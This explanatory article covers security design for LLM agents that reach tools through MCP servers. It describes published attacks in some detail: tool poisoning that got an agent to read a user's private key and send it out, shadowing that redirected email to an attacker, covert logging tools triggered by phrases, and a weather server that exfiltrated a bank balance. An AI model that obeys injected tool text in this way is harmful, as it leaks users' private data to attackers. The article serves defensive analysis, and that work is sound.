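# Security boundaries in tool-server architectures for LLM agents: one server or several

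## How a language-model agent reaches its tools

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it turns some of that output into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results to the model so it can produce the next step. Developers call the available actions tools. The code for them usually runs in tool servers, which are separate programs from the application that runs the model. A developer can put all of an agent's tools in one server, divide them among several, or place a gateway in front of many servers so that they look like one. The choice affects which programs hold which passwords, how much a faulty or hostile program can reach, and where an organisation can install checks. Some dangers hardly change with the layout because of how an agent uses tools.

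Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard. In November 2026, Anthropic put downloads of the MCP software kits at more than 700 million a month, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*). Automated build systems account for an unknown part of these downloads, but actual use has grown too. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request now carries everything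 a server needs to process it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### The parts of the system

The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It runs the model, holds the conversation and connects to the tool servers. For each server, the host creates one client, a connector that talks only to that server. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol assigns the host most of the security work: controlling which connections exist, obtaining the user's consent, enforcing policy and combining the material from all the clients. The full conversation stays with the host, and by design the servers cannot see into one another.

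Context means all the text the model reads at a given step: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools have returned. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

Take an office assistant with five tools. They allow it to:

- fetch a web page from any public address;
- read the user's mail;
- read files on the user's computer;
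- query the company's customer database;
- send a message to anyone, inside or outside the company.

Web pages and mail bring in text that strangers may have written. The files and the database hold the company's private material, and the message tool sends text out. All five could share one tool server, or each could have its own. Something in between is common. Zuplo, which sells API management software, surveyed 92 technical professionals in late 2025, and 70% of the MCP users among them had set up between two and seven servers, according to @IT's *MCPは「AIの業界標準になるのか」？* (2026). The figure is only a rough guide because the sample is small and the vendor has an interest in the subject.

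### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a sales manager asks the assistant which customers have contracts that end this month.

The host first has to find out which tools exist, so its client sends the database server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with an entry for each tool, containing a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The entry may also include annotations. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an introduction for developers, requires two, one for tools that only read data and one for tools that can modify or delete it. The server's developer writes these labels, and nothing in the protocol verifies them. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification therefore says that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

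The host then combines the lists from all its servers into a single registry and makes it available to the model. Many hosts place every description in the context, while others load descriptions on demand. The protocol leaves this step to the host. The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol states that the standard covers the exchange of context and does not dictate how an application uses its model or manages what the servers supply. Even when the five tools come from five servers, their descriptions end up next to each other in the same context.

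With the question and the tool descriptions in its context, the model writes a call, which is structured text that names the database tool and gives its arguments, here the first and last day of the month. The model only produces this request, in a format that the host recognises, and has no connection to the database.

The host picks out the call, finds the server that offers the tool and sends a `tools/call` request through the matching client. Ordinary code can inspect the call at this point, before it has any effect on the outside world. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that the client should show the user the arguments before sending it, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. These are only recommendations, so a host that sends every call without asking still conforms to the standard.

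The server runs the query, using whatever database account its operator has given it, and returns the rows. The host adds them to the context, and the model either answers the manager or makes another call. The specification recommends that clients also pass a tool's error messages to the model, because the model can often correct its arguments and try again. A hostile server can therefore place text in the context through a tool description, a successful result or an error.

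Tool lists can also change while the agent is running. A server may add a tool or reword an existing tool's description and notify the host, which typically fetches the list again and passes the updated version to the model. The NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities this way without a new request for consent.

If the manager now asks the assistant to send the list to a colleague, the model copies the customer names from its context into the arguments of a new call, and the host delivers them to the message server. The database server does not contact the message server. In ordinary operation, data moves from one server to another because the model wrote it into a call. Since the July revision, the identifiers that link calls to the same server also pass through the model. A server that has to connect one call with an earlier one, for example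 to keep a shopping basket open, returns an identifier, and the model repeats it in the next call.

### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process that the host starts on the user's own machine. The host exchanges messages with it over the process's standard input and output streams, an arrangement known as stdio. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over HTTP. The July revision defines these two transports and permits custom ones (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the Zuplo survey, 59% reported using HTTP and 34% stdio.

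The assistant's file tool would most naturally run on a local server, since the files are on the user's disk. The customer database and the mailbox are more likely to sit behind remote servers. A local server typically serves a single client, whereas a remote server may serve many and must tell them apart using credentials such as access tokens or keys. Remote requests also pass through network equipment that can inspect them. Since July, each remote request has had to include the method and the tool name in its HTTP headers, so a gateway can permit or refuse a call without reading the body.

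Local and remote servers carry different risks. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client unless someone restricts it. Even if its only tool reads files in the project folder, the server process can in principle open any document, key or browser profile that the user's account can open. A remote server doesn't have this access to the user's machine, but its operator sees every argument that the model sends to it. If the server keeps access tokens for many customers, a break-in exposes all of them.

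"Local" describes only where the program runs, and its data may come from elsewhere. A web-fetching tool on the user's laptop, for example, brings in pages written by strangers.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the assistant fetches a supplier's web page to which someone has added a paragraph instructing AI assistants to look up the customer list and send it to an outside address. The fetch tool returns the page, and the paragraph enters the context with the rest. If the model then writes a database query and a message, a host that does not require confirmation sends both to their servers, which carry them out. The attacker needs no password, and no program has to malfunction.

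Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in data that the model reads makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The text can arrive in a web page, an email, a file or a database field that customers fill in. It can also sit in a tool description, an attack called tool poisoning. The NSA warns of tool output that other agents may mistake for "executable prompts rather than passive content", and of instructions hidden in tool metadata.

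Programmers have largely solved a similar problem with databases. Well-written programs send commands separately from the values that users type in, and the database never interprets those values as commands. An LLM has no such separate channel. The host joins instructions, tool descriptions and tool results into one sequence, and the model computes each next piece of output from the whole sequence. Hosts mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions in tool results. This helps, but the marks are part of the same input and the training works only most of the time, so an attacker who can try many wordings may find one that works.

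A deeper difficulty is that users often want the model to act on what it reads. A manager who tells the assistant to deal with the requests in this morning's mail is asking it to treat sentences in the mail as instructions. Whether the assistant should follow a particular sentence depends on who actually wrote it and what the manager intended, and the text alone is often not enough to determine either. Better training may reduce this difficulty but does not remove it.

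According to MCP's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, so whoever builds the host and the servers has to enforce them. A cautious designer therefore assumes that the model may at some point write any call its tools allow, and asks what would stop that call.

### Terms from older security work

Computer security had a vocabulary for such questions long before language models, and most of it carries over.

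A security boundary is a line across which one party cannot read data or cause actions without passing a check that holds even if that party is hostile. The extreme case is complete isolation, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as a separation into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. Complete isolation would make an agent useless, since its tools have to return something, so the practical aim is a boundary with a controlled opening. The operating system enforces a boundary when it refuses to let the file server's process open the mail server's stored password. An instruction forbidding the assistant to send customer data outside the company is not a boundary, because it works only as long as the model complies.

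The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into the system or take something out. For the assistant, this includes every web page it may fetch, every email anyone sends the user, and the message tool, which can send data out.

Blast radius is everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. If a single server holds all five tools, an attacker who takes it over gets the mailbox, the files and the database. If the web-fetching tool runs in its own restricted process, an attacker who takes over that process may get only the ability to fetch web pages. An attacker who instead injects instructions into the model can try to use all five tools in either layout, because the model can call all of them.

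Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, is the rule that each program and user should have only the authority the task needs. For example, the assistant's database tool can use an account that reads names and contract dates but cannot change or delete records.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating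 system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler worked with authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first let programs switch explicitly between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules kept growing. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and grant access to it. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging output, and a file name alone would not open anything.

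The office assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. Whoever wrote the web page has no access to the customer database, but the assistant does, and the injected paragraph lets the writer use that access. The assistant is worse off in one respect, because its developers do not know in advance which sentence will prompt which call. The compiler's programmers knew which write served the user and which served the statistics, and lacked only a way to express it. Asking the model on whose behalf it is acting does little to help the host, because the model would base its answer on the same context that contains the attack.

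## What separate servers keep apart and what they share

If the company gives each of the office assistant's five tools its own server, a break-in can do less damage, but the model can still call all five tools. The table shows what the split separates and what stays shared.

| | All five tools in one server | Each tool in its own server | Effect of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One process handles mail, files and customer records | Each process handles only its own data | Separated |
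| Credentials | One program holds every password and token | Each program can hold only its own | Separated |
| Code flaws | A flaw in one tool can expose all five | A flaw exposes one tool and its credentials | Separated |
| Operator | One party runs everything and sees every argument | Each operator sees only the calls to its own server | Separated, if the operators differ |
| Update channel | One update can change every tool | One update changes one server's tools | Separated |
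| Context | The model reads all descriptions and results together | The same | Shared |
| Choice of tool | The model can call any tool after reading any text | The same | Shared |
| Approvals | One user answers every request for consent | The same | Shared |

The first five rows describe what a split makes possible, but the designer still has to implement it. Local servers under the same user account have separate memory, but unless someone restricts them, one can open the file in which another keeps its token. Splitting can also bring in more outside parties. A company that takes five servers from five developers has five update channels to watch, though it can split the servers without adding outside parties if it writes all five itself.

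The last three rows are the same however the servers are arranged, because the host assembles the context, runs the model and shows the consent requests.

### The route through the model

According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, servers should not be able to "read the whole conversation, nor 'see into' other servers". This is accurate for direct connections.

A route remains, and it runs through the model:

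1. Server A returns some text, and the host adds it to the context.
2. The model, influenced by that text, writes a call to server B.
3. The host delivers the call through B's own client, and B carries it out with its own credentials.
4. B's answer enters the context, and the model may copy it into the arguments of a later call to A.

An instruction has now travelled from A to B, and data from B to A, although the two servers never exchanged a message and every message they sent was well formed. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) points out that a single server cannot see the other servers that share its context, so B cannot detect the influence. The database server receives a valid query from its usual client whether the sales manager's question or a sentence in another server's tool description prompted it.

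The attacker doesn't have to run a server, as the supplier's web page showed. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes such an attack using three systems, where one supplies the instructions, another supplies the confidential data, and the third provides a way to send the data out. None of the three servers need be malicious or have bugs.

Data can cross between servers even without an attack. *MCPHunt* (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and access to eight MCP servers, and tracked fake credentials planted in the workspace. The study separates tasks that required a word-for-word copy from tasks where the agent could have left the credential out of the document it produced. In both, one action reads a sensitive value and a later action writes it somewhere else, and neither action looks harmful by itself.

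### Attacks through tool descriptions

A hostile server can manipulate an agent through its tool descriptions before the agent calls any of its tools. *MCP Security Notification* (Invariant Labs, April 2025) demonstrated this attack, called tool poisoning, on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description included instructions to first read Cursor's list of MCP servers and the user's private key for logging in to other machines, then pass the contents of both files in an extra argument. The agent read both files and sent their contents to the server.

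Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full argument, so the user could not see the key. The list of servers matters because such files typically hold the credentials for the other servers too. Even if each server kept its token in its own memory, the tokens leaked together through a file that the agent could read.

A second Invariant Labs experiment used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a hostile one with another addition tool. The addition tool's description included a claim that the email tool had a technical problem and that all mail had to go to a particular address. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Researchers call this shadowing. The attack worked without a call to the addition tool, because its description was in the context from the start. The trusted server sent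 the emails with its own credentials, and in the interaction log only the arguments of the email call showed the changed recipient.

A hostile server can also imitate a trusted server's tool, so that the model sends its call to the wrong place. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who copy the identity of a trusted server or exploit weak rules for naming tools. If the office assistant called an imitation of its messaging tool, the attacker could receive the message text directly. The software developer Willison (2025) also warns that a malicious server can intercept calls meant for a trusted one. A host can prevent identical names by adding the server's name to each tool's name, but the model still chooses between similar tools largely by reading their descriptions. When one team writes all the tools in a single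 server, nobody else can add a competing tool to that server's list.

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs noted that a rug pull combined with shadowing is especially hard to spot. The hostile server changes its description, the agent misuses the trusted email tool, and the log lists only calls to trusted tools. A host can detect the change by comparing each description with a stored fingerprint of the approved version, but every additional server adds descriptions to compare.

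### Covert logging and the weakest link

A hostile server can also use a tool to obtain a running record of the agent's work. The tool seems to serve a routine purpose, such as logging, but its description leads the model to pass along what it is working on, including material from other servers.

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) explains how an attacker can make this less conspicuous. In the tool's description, the attacker tells the model to hand over the conversation only when a trigger phrase appears, such as "thank you". The tool is then inactive most of the time, and a well-chosen phrase can select the most valuable conversations. Trail of Bits adds that an attacker might prefer the conversation to the computer because, in a carefully designed company system, the host may run in an isolated container with little of value in it.

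*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured this kind of attack. One compromised server offered a covert logging tool to an agent that was also connected to servers for other purposes. The agent called the tool autonomously in 90.7% of 360 interactions, and the attack captured 100% of the banking operations that involved other servers. The invocation rate measures only how readily a model makes the call, which an attentive user or a strict host could still stop.

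The same study formalises the "weakest-link property", which says that the least secure connected server limits the confidentiality of all the data the agent can access. If someone connects a hobbyist's recipe server to the office assistant, the confidentiality of the customer database then depends on the recipe server's security.

The property assumes that anything in the context can flow into a call to any server. This assumption fails if the host blocks some of those flows, or if the user opens the customer database in a separate conversation with no other servers connected. The property is a reason to connect fewer suppliers, whatever the number of servers. It is not a reason to merge the tools, because if the company moved the hobbyist's code into the same process as the database tool, that code could read the customer records directly, without going through the model.

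Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, showed how little skill such an attack requires. Their set-up took under two hours and added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server from Anthropic's documentation. The new code defined a prompt template (ready-made instructions that the user can select) and a tool that sent data to a free web address. The template presented the user's bank balance as useful for weather advice, since someone short of money might prefer a bus to a taxi in the rain. The researchers loaded this server into Claude Desktop next to a legitimate server connected to one author's Monzo bank account. When that author asked for a forecast, the agent looked up the balance and sent it to the web address with his location and the time.

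Claude Desktop asked for approval before every call, including the one that sent the data out. The user, who was one of the researchers, approved each request, so the demonstration shows that the route works but not how often an ordinary user would approve the same requests. Croce and South acknowledge that a cautious person might wonder why a weather service needs to send anything to an outside address. They also note that the victim must already have installed a banking server and have an access token that is still valid. They say that installing any server grants it access to all the other servers' data, but this goes further than their evidence, because the user could have refused at each step.

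The experiment exposes a weakness in approvals, which show the user one call at a time. Looking up a balance is harmless, and it is not unusual for a weather service to send back some usage data. The harm comes from doing one after the other, and seeing each call separately makes the connection hard to notice.

### State handles and sampling since July 2026

Since the July 2026 revision, the handles that developers use to link one call to another have passed through the model. Under the older versions, a remote server could instead keep a session identifier in the HTTP headers, outside the model's context. Now one server's handle is in the same context as every other server's text.

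Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, warns that a handle can leak through a support ticket, a chat message or a shared transcript, and that a malicious tool result can make the model use a handle supplied by an attacker. Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells protection against these problems, but the mechanism is sound. If the server requires only the handle, anyone who obtains it can use it. If the server also checks that the handle belongs to the caller, another user can't use a copied handle, and a handle belonging to an attacker will fail too. This check does not prevent injected text from switching the model between two objects that the same user owns.

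A handle that grants access to anyone who holds it resembles Hardy's capabilities. In one implementation published by the Agentic AI Foundation, each handle contains 128 random bits, so guessing one is infeasible. Randomness doesn't prevent copying, though, and hostile text in the context can contain instructions to copy the handle.

*Sessionless MCP*, the Model Context Protocol proposal that removed sessions, notes that client developers had never agreed on what a session covered. Some started one for each tool call and others for each launch of the application. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that if a server's developer guessed wrong, two conversations could share state through the same server, and instructions from one could influence the other. Handles make the state visible to anyone who audits the calls, but they also make it easier to steal, and server developers have to do the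 checking.

Roots, the list of working folders that a client gives to a server, never reliably kept servers out of a user's other folders. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, roots were informational and servers did not have to respect them. This contradicts Pik's further argument that MCP lost a means of limiting file access when the July revision deprecated roots.

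The revision also deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server request a completion from the host's model. With sampling, a server can write a prompt as well as supply descriptions, results and errors. The stated reasons for dropping it include low adoption and the difficulty of implementing it correctly, with human approval and other safeguards. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots*, it will keep working for at least twelve months, but developers of new servers should connect to a model provider directly.

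On connections that use the July version, a server can send a sampling request only in its reply to a call, so each request traces back to something a user or an agent started. A request sent at any other time fails with an error. Connections on older versions still allow servers to send requests at any time, so anyone assessing an existing system should check which version it uses and whether its host supports sampling.

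### Attack success with more servers

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) gives the most detailed figures on the number of servers. The study covers 847 attack scenarios. Maloyan and Namiot adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two published collections of tests for agents, and wrote the other 137 to cover sampling and attacks between servers. Four of their five MCP servers handled files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, and the fifth was an adversarial server of their own. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

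In one experiment, the attacker controlled one server while the researchers varied the total number of servers. The attack success rate was 47.8% with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, the rate of attacks spreading to other servers' operations was 72.4%.

They then varied how freely information could pass between servers, and recorded how many legitimate tasks the agent still completed.

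| Isolation between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve each flow between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict, no flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user roughly halved the attack success rate and lowered task completion by about seven points. Strict isolation stopped far more attacks, but the agent failed more than a third of its tasks. For example, it could no longer read a configuration file from one server and use its contents to query a database on another. Combining tools is much of the reason for having an agent. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation only reduced attack success from 61.3% to 47.2%.

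The middle row is probably optimistic because Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users review each request carefully. They acknowledge that people who see many requests may start clicking "Allow" out of habit. In the strict row, 8.7% of attacks between servers succeeded. This is unexplained, since none should have succeeded if nothing could pass between servers.

The comparison with a baseline without MCP, where the agent called the same tools as direct functions, is harder to accept. Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to MCP's lack of isolation between servers, but direct function calls have no such isolation either, since the host still places every function's description and result in one context. The researchers also kept the tools, the injected text and the prompting method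 the same, so the model should have received almost the same material in both conditions, and the two rates should have been close.

They do not explain the 19.7%. The baseline may have lacked a channel that the attack needed, such as a hostile tool description, or the two test programs may have presented tool results to the model differently. Either cause would lie in the host or the experiment and would reveal little about MCP. They also make a comparison with results that other researchers had published for the original tests, which gives a smaller increase of 7 to 15 percentage points, against 26.4 points overall in their own experiment.

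The experiment on the number of servers doesn't settle the choice of layout either. Each additional server brought more tools and data, so the five-server agent could do more and offered more to attack. A direct test would compare the same tools on one server and on five, but Maloyan and Namiot did not report such a test. Their 47.8% rate for a single server is also identical to their rate for instructions hidden in documents and other data that a server supplies. They may have used the same result for both, in which case the series from one to five servers compares different kinds of attack.

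The paper also proposes AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol that requires signed certificates for what a server may do, authenticates messages, labels the origin of sampling requests and controls the flow between servers. The text credits AttestMCP with reducing attacks between servers to 8.7%, but the isolation table gives that figure for strict isolation, where 61.8% of tasks are completed. AttestMCP asks the user by default, and for that setting the paper reports 31.7%, with 87.4% of tasks completed. A reader could easily combine the 8.7% with the 87.4%, although they come from different settings.

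The abstract needs a similar correction. It gives the effect of MCP as 23–41%, but these figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase in the results, which is 16.6 points for instructions in documents and other data.

The isolation results remain useful as a comparison within one system. As the mechanism would suggest, a host that restricts flows between servers stops many attacks but also blocks some legitimate work. The exact percentages come from three models that their makers have since replaced, so they can't be assumed to hold for a current system without testing it.

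### Pynt's estimate of 92% risk with ten servers

Figures from Pynt (2025), which sells API security software, seem to make a much simpler case against adding servers. Pynt analysed 281 MCP servers and put the risk at 9% for one server, 36% for two and over 50% for three. Its *State of MCP Security* gives 92% for ten. VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* presented that last figure as the probability of exploitation.

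If each server carried an independent 9% risk, the chance of at least one exploit among ten would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%, so the published figure must measure something else. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an independent summary, notes that the study's author, Golan Yosef, did not disclose how he derived the estimates.

The definitions make it possible to reconstruct them. Pynt looked for two traits in each server. It found that 72% offered a sensitive capability, such as running code or writing files, and 13% took in text from untrusted sources, such as web pages or email. It classed the 9% with both traits as high risk. Now suppose that someone picks several servers at random and asks whether both traits occur anywhere in the set, in the same server or in different ones. If 72% have only the sensitive capability, 13% only the untrusted input, 9% both and the remaining 6% neither, the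 probability for *k* servers is

1 − 0.78ᵏ − 0.19ᵏ + 0.06ᵏ

Here 0.78ᵏ is the chance that no server in the set takes untrusted input, and 0.19ᵏ is the chance that none has a sensitive capability. Both terms include the sets with neither trait, so subtracting them removes those sets twice, and the last term adds them back once. The formula reproduces Pynt's figures to the nearest percentage point.

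| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Both traits in the set, shares exclusive | Both traits in the set, shares overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | over 71% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

The match is close enough that Pynt probably used this method, and probably made an error in doing so. Pynt's wording suggests that the 72% and the 13% already include the 9% of servers with both traits. If so, the shares overlap, as in the last column, and the result for ten servers is about 75%.

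Either way, the estimate counts combinations of tools and does not measure successful attacks. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* calls them "high-risk compositions", which is more accurate than describing the estimate as a probability of exploitation. Some are certainly exploitable. In one case Pynt observed, a crafted email led an agent to run an attacker's code through a code interpreter. But the calculation leaves out how often a model follows injected text and whether the host asks for approval. It also assumes people choose servers at random, when in practice they choose tools that work together.

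The estimate doesn't help decide whether to divide the tools, because the risk depends on how many capabilities the agent has at once. An agent that can read strangers' email and run code has both traits whether the two tools sit in one server or two. If a company merged ten servers into one, that server would have the same combination and would be high risk by Pynt's definition.

### Whether the protocol or the host is at fault

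Researchers agree that text from one server can steer calls to another, but they disagree about who should fix it. Maloyan and Namiot blame the protocol. Hosts could warn users about text from a server, but Maloyan and Namiot note that the specification lets hosts omit the warning. None of the three hosts they examined distinguished sampling messages from the user's own. They argue that a rule in the protocol would take the decision away from each host's developers.

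Krakauer and Schaad also conclude that servers and gateways cannot address some threats, because instructions and data arrive in the same channel and mix in the model's context. They assign these threats to the protocol. But their framework takes a server developer's viewpoint and does not evaluate defences in the host. A host could therefore do part of what they assign to the protocol today, such as refusing to pass customer records to an outside server.

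Others locate the problem in the agent itself. In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an online discussion, lbeurerkellner, who co-wrote the Invariant Labs notification, argued that isolating the server programs from one another misses the point because the attack is a form of prompt injection. Willison similarly argues that models trust any text that sounds convincing enough. On this view, even if every message were perfectly signed and labelled, the host would still join the messages into one context, and the model might follow a malicious instruction despite the label showing which server sent it.

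Croce and South criticise the protocol for recommending, but not requiring, that hosts ask permission. They want users to be able to mark a server as sensitive and restrict what it shares with other servers. They also advise users to choose clients that enforce permission requests.

The evidence supports a rough division of responsibility between the host and the protocol. Only the host sees the whole context and every call before it goes out, so only the host can enforce rules about what passes between servers. It can do so without any change to MCP. The protocol can help hosts enforce those rules consistently by providing information such as reliable labels of origin, and it can make some protections compulsory. Until it does, two hosts that both conform to the standard can give the same servers very different protection.

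## Finding which tools are dangerous together

A host can block a dangerous flow between tools only if its developers know which combinations to look for. Reviewing tools one at a time can miss these combinations, just as approving calls one at a time can. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for all four calls, yet salary data ends up in an outgoing message.

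A permission check on a single tool determines whether a caller may use it. It doesn't cover where the data came from or what the model read before writing the call, though both affect the harm a call can do. Before the agent runs, a designer can find many dangerous combinations of tools using a short description of what each tool can do.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known test comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it has all of the following at once:

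- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

To steal data through the model, an attacker needs untrusted content that can carry instructions to the model, private data the model can read, and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

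Designers can easily overlook some of the ways data can leave a system. Willison notes that any tool that makes an HTTP request can send data out, and so can an image that the application loads or a link that the user clicks. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can leak data, because the model chooses the address and can include a customer's name in it. The website's operator can then read the name in the server's log. MCP's read-only annotation doesn't help identify this risk, because fetching a page changes nothing.

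Willison cites an attack on GitHub's MCP server in which that one server supplied all three properties. He also criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different suppliers. When researchers reported earlier data thefts of this kind, vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which the data could leave, but no vendor can do this for a combination of tools that the user has put together.

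Willison recommends avoiding the combination and distrusts products that claim to filter out attacks. A filter that stops 95% of attacks would fail by web security standards.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the assistant can read mail and change database records but cannot send anything out. An attacker could still email it an instruction to delete the customer list. The design passes Willison's test because no data leaves the company.

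### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), from the company that owns Facebook, widens the third property to include such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

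A new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously and needs supervision, such as human approval. The rule is modeled on one from the Chromium browser project. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, the project's guidelines have since 2019 told developers to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

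Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The designer can prevent this by removing any one property:

- Without [A], the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. This is weaker than it looks, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text.
- Without [B], it has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment. This is of little use to someone who wants help with a real inbox.
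- Without [C], it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

An agent's properties can also change during a session. Meta allows an agent to start with web access and later switch to internal systems if it loses the ability to communicate. The office assistant could research a supplier online. The host would then disable web fetching and messages before connecting the files. Text from the web would remain in the context and might still influence the model, but the model would have no tool for sending the files out. The host would have to keep web fetching and messages disabled until it discarded the context.

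In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers the damage that his trifecta leaves out. In an online discussion of the post, however, he objected that Meta's diagram marked [A] and [C] together as safe. For instance, a web page could make the office assistant send customers a fraudulent payment request from the company's address, even if the assistant had no access to private data. Willison acknowledged that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

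Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other security principles. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer. Both tests also treat each property as either present or absent, so a tool that can read one phone number gets the same label as a tool that can read every customer record. A designer still has to consider how much damage each combination could do when deciding which to deal with first.

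### Labelling the office assistant's tools

Either test can be turned into a procedure:

1. Label every tool with the properties it has. Judge this by what its code and credentials allow, not by its description.
2. List the combinations of tools whose labels together complete the set.
3. Record the minimal ones. A dangerous combination is minimal if removing any one of its tools makes the rest safe.

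Every larger combination that contains a minimal one is also dangerous, so the short list is enough to check any future set of tools.

The office assistant's labels for the trifecta are as follows.

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Yes | No | Yes | Strangers write the pages, and an address can carry data |
| Mail | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone can write to the user, and the mailbox is confidential |
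| Files | No | Yes | No | The user's own documents |
| Database | No | Yes | No | Customer records entered by staff |
| Send message | No | No | Yes | Messages can go to anyone |

No tool has all three labels. Of the ten possible pairs, four complete the set:

- **Web fetch and mail:** an email can contain instructions to request an address with text from other emails in it.
- **Web fetch and files:** a web page can contain instructions to read a document and put its contents into the next address.
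- **Web fetch and database:** the same attack works on customer records.
- **Mail and send message:** an email can contain instructions to forward the mailbox to a stranger.

Five tools form 32 subsets, counting the empty one, and 18 of them are dangerous. Fourteen contain web fetch and at least one of the three tools that read private data. The other four contain mail and the message tool but not web fetch. Each of the 18 includes at least one of the four dangerous pairs, so those pairs are the complete list of minimal dangerous combinations. A host that never allows both tools from any of these pairs in the same context avoids all 18.

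Checking pairs of tools is not always enough. Suppose the company replaced web fetch with a tool that takes no arguments and returns the latest supplier reviews from one website. The reviews would be untrusted, but the tool could not send data out. Any two of the review tool, the file tool and the message tool would be safe together, but all three would allow a leak.

With three properties, a minimal combination never has more than three tools, because each tool must contribute a property the others lack. For an agent with 50 tools, a program has to test at most 20,875 combinations (every single tool, pair and triple) out of more than a quadrillion possible subsets.

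### Dividing the tools between two contexts

The company can avoid all four dangerous pairs by using two separate contexts. One has mail, files and the database, so it can read private data and untrusted text but cannot send anything out. The other has web fetch and the message tool, so it can read untrusted text and send things out but has no access to private data. This is the only two-way split that works, because web fetch cannot share a context with mail, files or the database, and mail cannot share one with the message tool.

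The contexts provide this protection, not the servers. If one server holds all five tools, the host can still create the two contexts, but it has to hide some of the server's tools in each. With a separate server for each context, the host only has to choose which server to connect.

With this division, the sales manager can no longer ask the assistant to send a colleague a list of customers, because the database and the message tool are in different contexts. A third context containing files, the database and the message tool would solve this. It passes the trifecta test as long as nobody outside the company can write to the files or the database.

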